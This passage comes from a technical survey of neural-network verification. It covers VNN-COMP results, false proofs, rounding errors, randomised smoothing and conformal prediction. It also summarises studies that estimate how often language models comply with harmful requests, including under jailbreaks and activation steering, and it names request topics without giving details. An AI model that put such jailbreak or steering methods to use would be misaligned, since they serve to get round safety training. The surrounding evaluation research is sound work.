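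In 2025, 16 of the 25 benchmarks counted towards the main ranking, so the highest possible score was 1,600. In 2026, 24 of the 30 counted, which raised the highest possible score to 2,400.

| Tool | 2025 score | Proofs | Counter-examples | Wrong | 2026 score | Proofs | Counter-examples | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,567 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
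| Vibecheck | – | – | – | – | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,228 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 796 | 747 | 354 | 0 | 1,150 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 987 | 926 | 946 | 2 | 1,056 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| nnenum | 740 | 810 | 786 | 0 | 489 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 593 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 451 | 204 | 355 | 2 |

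The table shows the verdicts the organisers credited, but some of the 2025 proofs are false, as explained below. It omits five tools that entered in 2026 but not in 2025 and finished seventh or lower.

In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the 3,373 questions in the main ranking. That rate may not carry over to a new problem, because the people who propose benchmarks choose the networks and regions, and nearly a third of the questions concern a single family of tiny text classifiers. The totals for the two years aren't comparable because the benchmarks changed. One benchmark that appeared in both years has 200 questions about classifiers that sort small photographs into 100 classes. α,β-CROWN settled 129 of them in the first year and 160 in the second, with the same time limit but possibly different images.

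Some benchmarks come from industry. The aerospace supplier Collins contributed three networks that predict the remaining useful life of aircraft parts, because it needs this kind of evidence for certification. One property requires the prediction to stay stable when sensor readings change, and another requires it to move in the right direction. Seven tools settled all 62 questions in 2026 and found counterexamples for 17.

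Vibecheck, which came second, is largely the work of an AI system. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines most of the methods in the previous section and received no penalties for wrong verdicts.

### Why the size of a network is misleading

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the VGG-16 benchmark, but this doesn't show that verifiers can prove typical properties of networks that size. Some of the 18 properties let only one pixel change, while others let up to all 150,528 input values change. If only one pixel may change, the input region has at most three dimensions, one for each colour, and most ReLUs are likely to stay in one phase throughout it, which leaves the verifier few ReLUs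 to split even in a large network.

Other very large networks in the competition have few inputs. Some image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and another family has up to 67 million parameters and two inputs. No tool proved any of the 45 properties for three traffic-sign classifiers, though each classifier has fewer than two million parameters. Each property allows every pixel to change, and the classifiers use a function that jumps between −1 and 1 instead of ReLU. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the properties, and the other nine remain open.

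The permitted changes are often extremely small. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognises an object in a room when the camera moves. The best tools settled 99 of 100 questions in 2026, 93 of them with proofs. But the movements are on the order of a 0.00025-degree rotation or a shift of 0.00001 metres, which a car travelling at 25 mph covers in about a millionth of a second.

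The benchmark gives the verifier a box of images, bounded by the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the camera movement. Because the box lets every pixel vary independently, it includes many images that no camera position would produce. A larger movement would enlarge the box and add more of them. A proof over the box still covers the real movement, but a counterexample may be an image that the camera could never take.

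The benchmark closest to the pedestrian detector uses a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used object detector. The network divides a 52-by-52-pixel image into a grid and proposes five bounding boxes for each cell. A property holds if, after any permitted change to the pixels, at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 such properties. However, a much smaller network replaces most of the original detector in this benchmark, and a car's camera produces far larger images.

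Ladner and colleagues also report results for the best current certified training on small photographs in ten classes. One network classified 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% of the test set when each pixel could change by 2/255 of the brightness range. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. This second network misclassified more than four in ten ordinary images, too many for a detector in a car, so a useful proof for changes of 8/255 is not yet achievable for this kind of task.

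### Transformers and language models

Current language models and many image models are transformers. Their central operation, attention, compares pieces of the input, such as words or image patches, by multiplying numbers that all depend on the input. A function called softmax then turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Both steps are hard to bound. If attention gives two words scores between −1 and 1, each word's weight lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. Interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent, so it allows their sum to be anything from 0.24 to 1.76, although the actual sum is always 1. Splitting also helps less than it does for ReLU, which becomes exactly linear once a verifier fixes its phase, because softmax stays curved however finely the verifier divides its range.

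The transformers in VNN-COMP are very small. The two image classifiers have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, and they classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Transformers normally rescale each layer's values by an amount calculated from the input, but these two use fixed scaling instead. With pixel changes of 1/255 and a limit of 100 seconds, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties in 2026 and Vibecheck proved 111.

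A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200. The benchmark's designers had removed almost every image for which an attack could find a counterexample, so the benchmark probably wouldn't catch a tool that wrongly declared everything proved. ACT gave ten wrong verdicts on other benchmarks that year, and nobody has confirmed its extra proofs on this one.

Verifying a text classifier also requires deciding which inputs the region should contain. In the safeNLP benchmark, an existing language model turns each sentence into a representation, and a small network with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters classifies it. One such network recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The designers generate variations of a sentence that keep its meaning and draw the smallest box that contains their representations. The property to prove is that the network classifies every point in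 the box correctly. In 2026 two tools settled all 1,080 properties, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662.

These proofs cover only the small classifier, not the far larger encoder that produced the representations. The encoder may place a new paraphrase outside the box, and some points inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related approach to the whole of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It tests whether the predicted next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the input. The method estimates bounds from the network's derivatives and multiplies them by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it classified 54% of 50 samples as robust at a radius of 0.002, but random sampling revealed errors. A factor of 2 removed the known errors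 and lowered the share classified as robust to 40%. The larger factor makes false results less likely, but the method still isn't sound, because sampling can miss a counterexample.

The largest open-weight language models have a trillion parameters or more, at least 8,000 times as many as this version of GPT-2. They also generate answers hundreds of tokens long, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Even with a fast enough verifier, an engineer would have to define every acceptable answer to a question in terms of the network's outputs. For these models, researchers have turned to guarantees that hold only with a stated probability.

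### Controllers that act repeatedly

Proofs about single outputs also don't establish that a controller is safe over a series of decisions. Proving Property 3 of ACAS Xu shows that the network won't output "clear of conflict" when an intruder approaches head-on, but whether the aircraft avoids a collision depends on how it moves after each piece of advice and what the network advises next.

Engineers describe such a closed loop with the equation

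dx/dt = f(x, u),

where x is the state of the physical system, such as its position and speed, and u is the output of the network. A verifier starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's output for them, calculates where the system could go during a short time step, and repeats the process with the new set.

Errors accumulate quickly in this calculation. Suppose a network returns u = −0.5x and each step adds u to x. The true value of x halves at each step, so a starting value between −1 and 1 is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. Interval arithmetic treats u as independent of x, so the first step can add any number between −0.5 and 0.5, which widens the range to between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, the range extends from about −58 to 58. Tools for closed loops therefore use shapes that capture how the state and the control depend on each other.

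ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for verifying physical systems, has a category for neural network controllers. In 2026, four tools took part and were tested on 12 problems. The category is much smaller than VNN-COMP, and its organisers caution that the choice of problems may favour some tools.

Researchers can also prove stability without following the system through time. They train a second network that assigns a number to each state, then prove that the controller always moves the system to a state with a lower number. If this holds throughout a region, a proof about one step can establish stability over any length of time. VNN-COMP includes a benchmark of this kind for a drone that moves in two dimensions. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 of its questions, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, while no other tool proved any.

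These proofs depend on the equation or model that describes the physical world. In the drone benchmark, a small neural network approximates the drone's motion, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate. Similarly, a benchmark for steering an aircraft along a taxiway replaces the camera with a network that generates images from the aircraft's position and angle. Nine tools settled all 60 questions about it, but their proofs cover only images that the generator can produce.

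### How researchers check the verifiers

Verifiers can contain bugs, and although anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, most verifiers offer no equally simple way to check a proof. VNN-COMP can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

Two benchmarks test for such errors. SAT ReLU contains 100 logic formulas turned into networks, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Half the formulas have a solution, and the organisers know which ones. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples placed where ordinary gradient search is unlikely to find them. In 2025 every question had a counterexample, so any reported proof probably indicated a bug. The 2026 version also includes true properties. That year α,β-CROWN found 45 hidden counterexamples, PyRAT found 7 and CORA found none. α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong verdict on this benchmark.

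In the competition, wrong verdicts include missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate, a new tool, received 955 penalties in 2026. Its developer, David Shriver, attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out.

The 2025 totals also understate false proofs. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and searches for extreme values, then reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers credited it with 795 proofs on the safeNLP benchmark, although α,β-CROWN had settled every property and found only 433 true. At least 362 of SobolBox's proofs therefore conflict with a counterexample, but the main scoring penalised only 21 of its verdicts on that benchmark.

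NNV took first place in the same way on the benchmark of photographs in 100 classes. It received credit for 190 proofs out of 200 questions, although α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples to 29 of the questions. NNV's statistical method for larger networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees, probably explains the conflict. Under a second scoring system, which allowed counterexamples a small numerical error, SobolBox's wrong verdicts across all benchmarks rose from 55 to 437 and NNV's from 0 to 19.

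Two tools can also disagree because they parse the same property differently. The first version of VNN-LIB, the language in which the competition states properties, had no precise grammar, so every team wrote its own parser. Version 2.0, which Matthew Daggitt announced in December 2025 on the field's mailing list, *vnn-list*, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers for several programming languages. It can also express properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network, such as fairness and equivalence. All the benchmarks in the 2026 main ranking were available in the new version, though tools sometimes had to use the old one.

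A more thorough remedy is to have the verifier record its proof so that a simpler program can check it. For the two-input network in the previous section, the record would list the cases and why each is safe. For example, when both weighted sums are positive, y equals 2x₁. Since x₁ ≤ 1, y is at most 2, which contradicts y > 2.5. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole region and that the arithmetic in each is right. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose its splits, so a bug in the search cannot produce a false proof that passes. Isac and colleagues published a method for producing such records in 2022, and NeuralSAT's developers have since built their own. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require these records, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a long-term goal.

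*TorchLean* (2026) defines neural networks in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It uses the same definition of a network to run it and to reason about it, and can check bounds from interval arithmetic and CROWN. A correct proof may still describe a slightly different function from the one the hardware computes, so TorchLean also includes an explicit model of 32-bit arithmetic.

### When the hardware rounds differently

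Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits. The common 64-bit format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. As a result, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ evaluates to 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 evaluates to 1. A graphics processor divides long sums among many small units, so the order of addition can depend on the chip, the software version and the number of inputs it processes together.

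This can invalidate a proof even if the verifier accounts for its own rounding by using interval arithmetic and rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If the verifier cancels the two large numbers first, it obtains exactly 1 and correctly proves that the real value exceeds 0.5, but a device that adds the numbers in the other order still outputs 0.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish bounding a network's exact output from bounding its output when deployed, and show that common verification methods achieve only the first. They also built networks whose behaviour depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and all the verifiers they tested gave wrong guarantees for these networks. They argue that covering every possible deployment would require much more computation.

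Their networks were designed to mislead verifiers, so the experiment doesn't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. The result matters most when an engineer receives a network from a supplier they cannot fully trust. But rounding has also caused trouble when nobody intended it. In 2025 the VNN-COMP organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they published two sets of scores, one strict and one with a tolerance of 0.000001.

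A tolerance can make contradictory answers acceptable, because a true property may become false when its limits are loosened slightly. In 2026 the organisers therefore required every counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly, and ran the network in one fixed software environment. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result didn't count against tools that had reported a proof.

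A benchmark about adaptive cruise control illustrates the effect. It has 50 questions. α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each got credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one question must have both a credited proof and a credited counterexample, most likely because the network's output lies extremely close to the limit.

One way to account for rounding is to prove the property with a margin for error. When a computer adds n numbers, in any order, the error is at most about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error from a single rounding. For 32-bit numbers u is about 0.00000006, so a sum of a thousand numbers of size 1 is off by at most about 0.06. If a verifier allows for this error in every unit, and for the rounding of each product, its proof holds for any order of addition. However, the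 actual error is usually much smaller than the allowance, and the allowances grow from layer to layer, so the verifier may fail to prove a property that a deep network does satisfy. Many AI chips also use 16-bit formats, for which u is thousands of times larger.

Developers can also use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as a whole number of small units. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order as long as the total fits in the available space, so every device can produce the same output. The verifier must account for the rounding after each multiplication, and the developer must show that no total overflows and that the lower precision hasn't made the network less accurate.

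Software-level verification instead examines the program that will run on the device, including its exact order of operations and rounding. The proof therefore also covers mistakes developers make when converting a trained network into code. But exact reasoning about floating point is far slower than reasoning about real numbers, and the proof no longer applies if a new compiler or library reorders the additions. The method is much more realistic for a controller with a few hundred neurons than for a camera-based detector.

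## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

When a network is too large to verify exactly, an engineer can run it many times and draw statistical conclusions from the results. These conclusions have a small, stated chance of being wrong. The error comes from an unlucky draw of noise in randomised smoothing, an unlucky draw of cases in conformal prediction, and an unlucky sample of responses in the bounds for language models.

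### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier with one that is easier to make guarantees about, called the smoothed classifier. It makes many copies of a photograph, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ independently to every pixel value in each copy, classifies the copies with the original network and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

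Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far someone can alter an image before the smoothed classifier might change its answer. If the network answers "pedestrian" for at least a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, the answer stays the same for every altered image at a distance of less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a normally distributed quantity has a 99% chance of being less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is therefore about 1.16. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1.

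The proof relies on the overlap between the cloud of noisy copies of the original photograph and the shifted cloud produced by altering it. Because the clouds overlap, the share of "pedestrian" answers can fall only gradually. Cohen and colleagues showed that it falls fastest when the network's decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the shift. If 99% of the copies lie on the correct side of such a surface, it must be 2.33σ away from the original photograph. A shift of 2.33σ then puts the centre of the cloud on the boundary, with half the copies on each side. Any other network with the same p still classifies at least half the copies correctly after the same shift. The proof uses no property of the network except p, so it works for any size and architecture.

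A guarantee with a radius of 1.16 covers few of the changes that weather and lighting cause. The radius allows one pixel value to go from black to white, but when a change of the same size is spread evenly over the 150,528 inputs of a network like VGG-16, each input moves by less than 1/255. Brightening the whole image by 1% of the range amounts to a distance of 3.9, more than three times the radius.

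### The cost of sampling

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer, then 100,000 new ones to count how often that answer occurs. The Clopper–Pearson method turns this count into a lower bound on p, the value at which a count at least this high would have probability α, here 0.001. The chance that the procedure returns too large a radius is then at most 0.1%. This probability is over the noise alone, because the photograph is fixed. It is not the chance that an attack succeeds, and the certified answer may still be wrong.

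The bound is looser with fewer copies. For σ = 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.99 if 99% of 1,000 copies get the same answer, and about 1.15 if 99% of 100,000 do.

The number of copies also limits the radius, even when every copy gets the same answer. The probability that n copies all agree is pⁿ, and setting this equal to α gives a lower bound on p of α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies the bound is 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed 3.81σ. The limit is 3.20σ with 10,000 copies and 4.35σ with a million. To certify larger changes, a developer has to raise σ, which adds more noise to the image and makes the classifier less accurate.

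*LipNeXt* (2026), which favours deterministic guarantees, argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate takes many more copies. The second claim seems overstated, because with 100,000 copies, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the cap only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one photograph. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025), Lei, Berner and colleagues needed 101 seconds with their most accurate model and measured 52 minutes for a competing method that used only 10,000 copies.

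A developer can certify images in advance, but the product must still run the smoothed classifier. Even with only 100 noisy copies of each image, this took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds per image, which is too slow for a camera that delivers ten images a second. The classifier also abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. Using 10,000 copies reduced this to 1%. An attacker can force abstentions even within the certified radius, so a car would need a safe response to them.

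Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, run the network once instead of on many noisy copies of the image, and report speeds up to 494 times higher on small devices. They estimate how noise would affect the output with a mathematical model that treats most of the network as linear near the image. Their confidence bound accounts only for the randomness of draws from this model, so the certificate also depends on how well the model matches the network.

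### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly and certifies to at least a given radius. The standard large dataset for this test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

An ordinary classifier does badly on such noisy images because it was not trained on them. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy photographs. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) instead puts a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because the two can be treated as one network. This method certified 71% of images at a radius of 0.5 without any retraining. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour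 and colleagues (2025) found that the denoiser's errors make the classifier less accurate, and trained the classifier on particularly harmful ones. Lei and colleagues trained a single network to both denoise and classify, which is much faster.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Lei and colleagues, 2025 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.0% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 51.2% | 64% |
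| 2.0 | 19% | 32.6% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | – | 29% |
| Images tested | 500 | 500 | 100 |

The highest figures are the least certain. With only 100 images, sampling error alone is about nine percentage points either way at a radius of 0.5, so 74% is not clearly better than the 71% from 2022. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000 copies, which caps the radius at 1.6 when σ is 0.5. For radii of 2 and above they had to use σ = 1, and the share of images classified correctly, certified or not, fell from 79% to 68%.

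Because a model that always gives the same answer is robust, *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) recommends reading certified accuracy together with ordinary accuracy. Both measures may still not be enough for a pedestrian detector. If 90% of the test images contain no pedestrian, a detector that always answers "no pedestrian" scores 90% on both. The developer needs separate figures for the images that contain pedestrians.

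### Conformal prediction

Unlike smoothing, which guarantees that an answer is stable, conformal prediction lets the system return a set of answers instead of one and limits how often the right answer is missing from that set.

The developer takes n labelled cases that were not used in training and scores each by how badly the network did on it. A common score is one minus the probability that the network assigned to the true answer. The threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1) times the desired coverage, rounded up. For example, with 99 cases and an accepted error rate of 10%, the desired coverage is 90% and the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

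For a new image, the system returns every answer whose score is at or below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it returns every answer with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to "pedestrian", 0.35 to "cyclist" and 0.10 to "empty road", the system returns the set {pedestrian, cyclist}, and the car can brake because neither is safe to ignore.

If the new case is no different in kind from the 99 old ones, the score of its true answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score falls at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the lowest 90, so the set contains the true answer with a probability of 90%, or slightly more if scores can tie. This guarantee holds even if the network's probabilities are inaccurate, although poor ones tend to produce larger sets.

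This probability accounts for the random draw of both the calibration cases and the new case. The true coverage of a threshold set from 99 calibration cases varies from one draw of those cases to another, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is about one point.

The 90% is also an average over all kinds of cases. If 95% of the images show daylight and 5% show night, coverage could be 94% by day and 14% at night and still average 90%. If the developer can name the groups that matter, calibrating separately for each one solves this, but each group needs enough labelled cases of its own. It isn't possible to calibrate separately for every individual image.

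Coverage alone doesn't make the sets useful. A system that returned every possible answer nine times out of ten, and no answer otherwise, would have 90% coverage without using the image. Developers therefore also compare the sizes of the sets.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The counting argument assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order they could have arrived in is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this assumption, but it fails if, for example, a driving system is calibrated in summer and used in winter. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls such violations "all too common".

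A change in the mix of cases is enough to break the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that coverage drops when hard cases become more frequent and rises above the target when easy ones do. In the example above, coverage would fall from 90% to 54% if half the driving were at night.

One remedy is to weight each calibration case by how much more or less common that type of case has become. If night driving rises from 5% to 50% of cases, each night image gets a weight of 10 and each daylight image about 0.53, and the developer sets the threshold using these weights. This works if the weights are right and the relation between images and correct labels hasn't changed. It also uses the data less efficiently, because only about five of 99 calibration cases show night, and those five carry half the total weight.

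*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) lists other approaches. Some handle label shift, where pedestrians become more or less common but look the same as before. Distributionally robust methods account for a range of possible shifts, which generally means a higher threshold and larger sets. A growing number of methods handle data that arrive over time, where a system can adjust its threshold as it receives the true answers, though a car rarely receives them while driving.

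Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, study the case where new images have no labels. They use the classifier's predictions as labels and prove a lower bound on coverage, which depends on the classifier's loss on the old data and on how far the inputs within each class have shifted. In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, coverage fell less with their method, but the prediction sets were larger. The bound assumes a limit on the shift, which is hard to establish without labels.

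### Bounds on rare outputs of language models

A language model usually samples its words at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request a thousand times and then comply. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (July 2026), Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues set out to bound the probability p that a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt.

They fix the sampling settings and a maximum length of 128 tokens, and assume an oracle that can label any full or partial response as harmful or harmless. The oracle may be a program, another model or a person. They also assume that once a response becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows.

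The simplest approach is to sample n responses to the same prompt, count the harmful ones and apply Clopper–Pearson. This gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of a harmful response, with 95% confidence over the random sampling of responses. If none is harmful, the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For twelve harmless responses, the upper bound is 26%. A tester would need about 3.7 million harmless responses to bring the upper bound below one in a million.

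Their main contribution is a lower bound on p that holds with certainty. All possible responses form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and the model supplies the probability of every branch. If the first token has a probability of 0.01, the second has a probability of 0.02 after it, and the oracle labels the pair harmful, then p is at least 0.0002. The program adds this amount to a running total, stops exploring that branch and looks for others. The total can never exceed p, because the branches don't overlap and each leads only to harmful responses.

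To find harmful branches quickly, the program uses the model's internal activations. It averages them separately over 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses, takes the difference between the two averages as a "harmful direction", and explores branches that are probable and close to this direction. If the direction predicts harm poorly, the bound will be lower but still valid.

The table gives results at a temperature of 1.0, the most random setting tested, with the models limited to the ten most likely tokens at each step. Both methods had a budget of 1,000 generated tokens.

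| Model and subject of the request | Harmful share of samples | 95% bounds from sampling | Exact lower bound from tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosive ingredients | 0 | 0 to 26.4% | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosive ingredients | 0 | 0 to 5.2% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, bank robbery | 8.6% | 2.4% to 20.7% | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wi-Fi hacking | 4.7% | 0.6% to 16.1% | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

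In the first two rows, the tree search proved that harmful responses were possible when sampling had found none. In the last two, sampling gave a lower bound at least millions of times higher than the tree search did. The exact bound from the tree search can therefore show that a model is not perfectly safe, but it can be far below the true probability. A safety argument needs an upper bound, which here still comes from ordinary sampling. That put Phi-4's probability of a harmful response below 26.4%.

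The result also depends on the assumption that a harmful partial response stays harmful as it continues. This held in the four tests because the oracle flagged any response containing a listed word, but such an oracle would also flag a refusal that mentioned one. A judge that assesses meaning might change its verdict as the response continues, and the total could then exceed p.

### Estimates without a guarantee

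Other researchers try to estimate p closely instead of bounding it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by showing why a single response to each prompt is a poor test. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around the models' safety training. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely response, but with 74.0% at least once in 10,000 sampled responses to each. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

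Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid taking 10,000 samples per request. They alter the model's activations to create an unsafe version, sample from that, and correct for the difference. Suppose a harmful response has a probability of 0.0001 in the real model and 0.1 in the unsafe one. It will appear in about a tenth of the samples, and they count each appearance as 0.001, which gives an average of 0.0001, the real probability. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

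The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can be far too low. Suppose the real model also gives a harmful response with probability 0.001, but the unsafe version gives it only once in a million times. A thousand samples from the unsafe version will almost certainly miss it, so the estimate will be 0.0001 instead of 0.0011, and nothing in the result would reveal the error. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples, but these are too few to confirm the smallest estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4.

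Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study a different probability, that of a random input making a language model choose a particular token. Their models always choose the most likely token, and the events they study occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Methods that search for such inputs often find none and return an estimate of zero. Another method splits the activations from n inputs into two parts and recombines them into n² artificial cases, but it treats the parts as independent and tends to overestimate the probability.

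The paper's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If one in ten of the cases that reach each of nine stages passes it, the overall probability is one in a billion, and no stage requires a huge sample. The method draws cases from a fitted model of the activations, so its accuracy depends on how well that model fits. In tests on transformers with one to four layers, it was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, as they might in a safety audit, the method that overestimates could do better.

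### From one prompt to many

A bound for one prompt may not hold for a slight rewording of it. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised the estimated probability that Phi-4 would comply from about one in a million to 19%.

Some guarantees therefore treat the prompt as random too. *Lumos* (2025) does this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. It samples 50 jailbreaks for each of ten requests and bounds the share of safe responses. For the model Qwen3-4B, the bounds were 79% and 100% on one request, and 0% and 21% on three others, which is low enough to show that the model is unsafe against these attacks. The bounds apply only to jailbreaks drawn in the same way, and an attacker could invent a different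 kind.

Developers can also invalidate a bound by choosing which results to report. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, a 2026 paper, covers language models that screen inputs for malicious content. A developer who tries 20 instructions for such a model and keeps the one with the best test result will tend to pick one whose result was partly luck. To correct for this, the developer can divide the permitted probability that the bound is wrong by the number of candidates. If the chosen instruction missed none of 1,000 malicious examples, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 0.30% if it was the only candidate, but 0.60% if it was the best of 20.

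## Testing with coverage measures, mutants and transformed inputs

Testing a network means running it on chosen inputs and checking its outputs, so the tester needs a way to know which outputs are right. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, and whatever supplies the right answers is an oracle. The oracle for the braking rule is the written requirement, under which the car must brake fully for a pedestrian 1.4 seconds away. For the pedestrian detector, a person usually has to look at each image and label it.

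Labelling is expensive, and some tasks are hard even for experts. Pei and colleagues give the example of a network that detects malicious programs. A security professional often cannot tell whether a file is harmful without running it in isolation, which takes too long for a large test set. Testers have therefore looked for ways to find errors on unlabelled inputs.

### Comparing networks and transforming inputs

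Differential testing gives the same input to several networks that do the same job. If one steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. DeepXplore (Pei et al., 2017) searches for such disagreements. It starts with an image on which the networks agree and calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect each network's output. The calculation resembles backpropagation, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. The tool then alters the image step by step to change one network's answer while keeping the others' the same. The user can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as different lighting.

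Pei and colleagues tried this on 15 networks trained on five datasets. On average, the tool took less than a second on a laptop to find an input that exposed an error. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left at a bend but turned right into the guardrail when the image was slightly darker. Retraining on the inputs the tool found raised accuracy by up to 3%.

Differential testing misses any mistake that all the networks share. Shared mistakes are likely, since Szegedy and colleagues found that many adversarial examples fool networks trained on separate data. Sekhon (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, observed that the networks sometimes agreed on a wrong label and that the comparison sometimes flagged correct answers as errors. Many tasks also have few good networks to compare, and the same experts may have built them all in the same way.

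Metamorphic testing needs only one network. The tester transforms an input in a way that has a known effect on the right answer, then checks whether the output matches. Often the answer should stay the same, as when an image of a pedestrian is made darker. Sometimes it should change predictably. For example, mirroring a picture of a road should turn a steering angle of 10 degrees left into 10 degrees right. Local robustness is the same type of requirement for very small changes. A verifier tries to prove it for every permitted change, while a metamorphic test tries only some of them. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Tian and colleagues used image transformations to test networks for autonomous driving.

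A network can pass a metamorphic test by making the same mistake twice, such as missing a person in both the original and the darker image. The tester must also be sure that the transformation doesn't change the right answer in a way the test doesn't account for. Rotating a handwritten 6 far enough turns it into a 9, and enough artificial fog hides a pedestrian from people too.

### Neuron coverage

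Testers also need to know when they have tested enough. For the braking rule they can look at structural coverage, but a single image usually executes all of the detector's code. Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead. The neuron coverage of a test set is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test:

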